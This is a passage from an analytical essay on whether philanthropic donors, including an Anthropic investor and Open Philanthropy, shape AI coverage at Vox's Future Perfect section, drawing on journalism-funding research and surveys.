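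Donors could still have increased the amount of AI coverage without changing the section's priorities. If a fifth of a section's articles are about AI and a grant lets it publish twice as many articles overall, the number about AI doubles too. Something like this probably happened when BEMC's money arrived in 2021.

Scott and colleagues explain how newsrooms can end up covering a foundation's favorite subjects without anyone feeling pushed. The foundations seldom advertised what they wanted to fund, because they feared that newsrooms would chase the money. "We hold our cards close to our chest," one representative said. Instead, journalists and funders met repeatedly to look for "areas of alignment," in one case for almost three years. Journalists could then truthfully say they had wanted to do the work anyway. The coverage still clustered around the interests of the most active foundations.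 Human trafficking and global health received a lot of support, more than human rights and press freedom did.

The outlets Scott and colleagues studied also moved away from breaking news and toward longer explanatory articles on neglected subjects. Future Perfect publishes much the same kind of article, though Matthews and Klein seem to have wanted such a section before they had a grant. Most of the outlets also had to show their funders what effect their work had. We can't tell from the interviews how closely Vox resembles these outlets, since many of them depended almost entirely on foundations, and Scott and colleagues expected weaker effects elsewhere. Vox as a whole earns money in several ways, but Future Perfect depends on grants much more than the rest of the site.

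For *The New Advertisers* (2019), Ferrucci and Nelson interviewed 37 journalists at 30 American nonprofit newsrooms and seven employees of five foundations. In a summary quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), they wrote that foundation funding "did not push journalists to pursue or avoid specific topics." But the journalists did complain of pressure, mostly to use fashionable technology such as virtual reality, to consult audiences more, and to promote the foundation's work at conferences. One said, "If someone was paying us to do something, we did it no matter what."

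Both findings can be true. Ferrucci and Nelson studied what journalists perceived, and a reporter hired to cover global health may never feel pushed toward the subject, because her editor and a foundation agreed on it before she arrived. Asking Future Perfect's writers whether a donor had changed their topics could miss the same kind of influence.

Funders give mixed reasons for supporting news. In the 2023 survey, 45% said they mainly wanted to strengthen a free press, 20% said they wanted to advance their own agenda, and another 20% said both equally. NORC reports that 57% had paid for news on issues where they were trying to change policy or public behavior. Donors worried about AI who fund both AI safety groups and news about AI would therefore be doing something common, though the 2015 and 2023 surveys both identified this practice as the greatest risk to a newsroom's independence.

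#### The section on growth

Donor money affected Vox's topics more obviously in December 2025, when the site started a section called The Case for Growth. In the launch article, Vox defined growth as raising output and productivity, making energy "cheaper and cleaner," developing new technology, and giving more people a share in all this. Arnold, a billionaire who made his fortune trading energy, funds the whole section through his philanthropy.

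Johnson objects that Arnold also sits on the board of Meta, which needs huge amounts of electricity for its AI data centers. Arnold has said he thinks Meta wanted a director who knew about energy. Articles in favor of building power plants faster and loosening regulation could therefore help a company he oversees. Johnson credits Vox for disclosing Arnold's funding at the end of every article in the section, but Vox doesn't explain how he or Meta might benefit. The complaint is reasonable, because a sentence about Meta would match what Vox did in its note about BEMC on its interview with Amanda Askell, where it told readers that the donor had invested in Anthropic.

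Johnson is less convincing when he treats shared goals as a sign of something more. He points out that Meta issued a press release about clean energy for AI the day before Vox announced the section, but he reports no contact between the two companies. Many people with no connection to Meta want cheaper electricity and more housing. Arnold may be one of the many donors who pay for arguments they sincerely believe.

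Bryan Walsh wrote about AI from two different angles in late 2025. He attacked OpenAI's video generator for spreading "AI slop." In another article, which Johnson includes in the criticism of the growth coverage, Walsh wanted more attention for "pro-social uses of AI," especially in scientific research. These views are compatible, but an editor with a grant for articles about growth has more reason to commission the second kind of article. A donor can therefore change the balance of coverage without any writer saying something they don't believe.

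### Choice of staff

Donors might also influence coverage through the people a newsroom hires. No evidence has come to light that a donor was involved in hiring at Vox, or that Vox chose believers in effective altruism to please funders. But the writers' own commitments are plain. Piper ran Stanford's effective altruism group as a student. Matthews wrote on the EA Forum that he cared "a lot about persuading people of core EA ideas," including the importance of future people.

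Matthews held such views before Rockefeller offered any money, so the staff's beliefs seem to have attracted later donors, rather than the donors shaping those beliefs. The section was never limited to members of the movement. Sigal Samuel came from The Atlantic in early 2019, and writers on Vox's science, health and climate teams also contributed articles.

Grants can still determine which journalists' careers last. Scott and colleagues describe two outlets, the International Reporting Project and Humanosphere, that closed partly because their staff were unwilling or poorly suited to court foundations. More accommodating journalists were more likely to stay in the business. Similarly, a donor to Future Perfect could help writers with certain convictions keep their jobs without changing what they believe.

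Piper later moved to The Argument, a magazine that launched in 2025. That June, Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Piper had said in 2019 that Future Perfect would probably turn down money from the same funder because readers might doubt its writers' independence. That concern applies to The Argument too. But the grant came a year after her reports on OpenAI, so it is very weak evidence that donors influenced them.

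Matthews joined Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, in December 2025, according to its *Dylan Matthews* page. He is an associate program officer working on grants for its abundance and growth fund. The move therefore doesn't fit well with the theory that he covered AI risk sympathetically to get a job in AI safety. His new job is much closer to the subject of Vox's growth section, which started the same month, but Arnold was funding that section. Neither Matthews nor Vox appears to have said when he began discussing the job, or whether he then stopped covering the organization and its grantees.

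#### The Tarbell fellowships

The argument over hiring became public in late 2025, in a dispute about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell pays early-career reporters to work in other newsrooms, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about Tarbell's funding from one of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute. NBC then quietly added a disclosure, which should have been there from the start. The Washington Examiner reviewed work by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, but it did not compare them with other AI reporters, who may write about the same topics. Tarbell replied that it had a "strict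 firewall" and never directed coverage, assignments or angles. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning and media, answered that Tarbell had already used its influence by choosing the fellows.

That objection is weaker against Vox, which hires its own writers. The Verge hosted Tarbell fellows while Vox Media owned it, but none is known to have worked at Vox itself. The lesson about disclosure applies more directly, because Piper's section had funding from an Anthropic investor and OpenAI could have made a similar complaint about her 2024 reports. Such complaints are likely to become more common. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) has since linked organizations that warn about AI to supporters of Anthropic. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell has also pledged $10 million for AI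 journalism by the end of 2027, including grants to newsrooms. A newsroom that receives such a grant would be in much the same position as Future Perfect.

### Caution about the next grant

Reporters who want a grant renewed may avoid upsetting the donor, and this is the hardest influence to detect. Good evidence would be an account from someone who saw it happen, or a pattern of covering donors more gently than similar people who gave nothing.

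Scott and colleagues cite a study of investigative outlets in Africa in which journalists worried that funders who disliked their approach would not renew their funding. Its author, Ntibinyane Ntibinyane, called this "passive editorial interference." In the survey by Preston and colleagues, 4% of for-profit newsrooms said they had at times avoided an issue because of a funder's other activities, and 10% said they had increased coverage of an issue a funder cared about, while 78% said they had never considered funders' interests. If all 138 newsrooms answered, about six had avoided an issue and about 14 had increased their coverage of one.

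These figures are probably too low. Avoiding a story to protect a funder is embarrassing to admit, and the person who filled in the survey may not have known which stories reporters had decided not to propose. Still, newsrooms were more likely to report giving extra coverage to funders' favorite issues than avoiding awkward ones. Anyone checking Vox for donor influence should therefore look for unusual enthusiasm as well as missing stories.

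Johnson calls Vox's articles on Bill Gates, Dustin Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Arnold "sycophantic," but he doesn't compare them with its coverage of billionaires who have no connection to its funding. Future Perfect has criticized rich philanthropists, as in Piper's *The problem with Jeff Bezos's $2 billion gift to charity*. That article is only weak evidence of independence, because Bezos is not known to have funded the section.

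Future Perfect's funding makes this kind of caution plausible. NORC notes that commercial newsrooms used to have so many advertisers that none had much power, and that the risk is greater when a newsroom has few funders or covers one topic that a funder is campaigning on. Future Perfect covers many topics, but for much of its history one known donor has given far more than the others. Several donors of similar size would protect its writers better than another rule in Vox's ethics policy, because the section could keep running if one of them left.

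Scholars are unlikely to settle soon whether donors shape the coverage. Lincoln (2025) writes that research on journalism philanthropy remains limited despite the growth in funding. Most existing studies ask people about influence they may not have noticed.

### What the OpenAI reports can prove

Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements are poor evidence that the section is independent of its donors, though defenders of donor-funded journalism can cite them. The reports are excellent evidence of her competence, since she was right about the contracts and OpenAI released most of its former staff from them. But they also suited donors who feared that AI companies were reckless, as well as an investor in one of OpenAI's competitors. A section that always protected its donors would have had no reason to avoid publishing them.

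Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks Future Perfect is equally likely to be independent or to protect its donors, and that either kind of section would have a 90% chance of publishing the OpenAI documents if it were given them. The reader would then learn nothing from the published reports about which kind of section Future Perfect is.

Now suppose the section obtains equally damaging documents about Anthropic. An independent section might have an 80% chance of publishing them, and one that protects its donors only a 20% chance. If the article appears, the reader should think the section is 80% likely to be independent. A story against a donor's interest is better evidence of independence because a biased newsroom would probably not have run it.

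The lack of such a story is much less informative, because outsiders don't know whether Vox ever had one to publish. If the section had only a one-in-ten chance of obtaining the Anthropic documents, an independent section would publish nothing 92% of the time and a biased one 98% of the time. A reader who started with even odds and saw no article should move only to about 52% in favor of bias. Future Perfect's failure to investigate Anthropic's severance agreements is a reason to be curious, but it is far from proof that the section was protecting anyone.

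Vox has published some work that a donor might have disliked. Matthews's profile of Anthropic contained real criticism, though he wrote it with the company's cooperation. Piper's interview with Bankman-Fried was much more damaging, but by then he had no more money to give. A stronger test would be an investigation of a current donor's company, based on documents the company wanted to keep secret. No such investigation by Future Perfect is publicly known.

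This weakness in the evidence for independence doesn't make the OpenAI reports less true. A donor may pay for reporting to hurt a competitor, and the competitor may still have done what the reporter says. In the NBC case, Tani writes that OpenAI was frustrated by who paid the reporter, not by the reporting. Its complaint gave readers useful information about a conflict of interest but didn't rebut the story.

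A funder's motive should matter more to readers when they can't check a claim themselves. Anyone could read the contracts Piper published, but readers had to rely more on the reporting when Samuel quoted anonymous sources about Altman's character. Donors' interests are a fair reason to look for a second source in such cases.

### Advertisers, subscribers and companies

Without grants, Vox would still face pressure, because it would have to rely more on advertisers and paying readers and would still need interviews with the companies it covers.

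| Pressure | What it encourages | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Articles that many people will open | Slow work on dull subjects |
| Subscriptions and memberships | Work that existing readers value | Articles that annoy them |
| Access to companies | Articles that keep executives talking | Investigations that could end the interviews |
| Grants | Long-term work on subjects donors care about | Criticism of donors and their investments |

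Outlets that depend on advertising probably benefit from frightening stories about AI. Freethink quotes a Guardian writer who said that an article on the worst outcomes from AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. An essay calling for a slower race to build "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. So if Future Perfect publishes more about AI disasters than about AI's benefits, that alone is little evidence of donor influence, because an outlet funded by advertising might do the same.

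Subscription revenue depends more on loyal readers than on clicks, but those readers have opinions too. Matthews wrote that Vox had "a lot of evidence internally" that its audience leaned left, and that when he was trying to persuade people he tended to choose arguments that would make sense to them. That is sensible for an advocate, but a newsroom that depends on such readers could become reluctant to tell them things they don't want to hear, and no one would see a disclosure note about it.

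Companies can exert pressure without paying anything. Matthews needed Anthropic's permission to sit in on its meetings, and a reporter who expects to ask for such permission again has a reason to soften criticism. The OpenAI investigation was less vulnerable to this pressure because Piper relied on leaked documents and former employees. Grants can reduce the pressure by paying a reporter for the months it takes to find sources a company doesn't control.

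The pressures from donors, subscribers and advertisers mostly favor general warnings about AI. Frightening stories attract readers and suit worried donors, and many of Future Perfect's writers sincerely believe them. A long investigation of an AI lab would have much less support if the lab had a good reputation for safety, gave reporters access and had a donor as an investor. Ideally, these pressures would offset one another, with subscribers paying for work that advertisers wouldn't, and advertising revenue making it easier to risk offending a donor.
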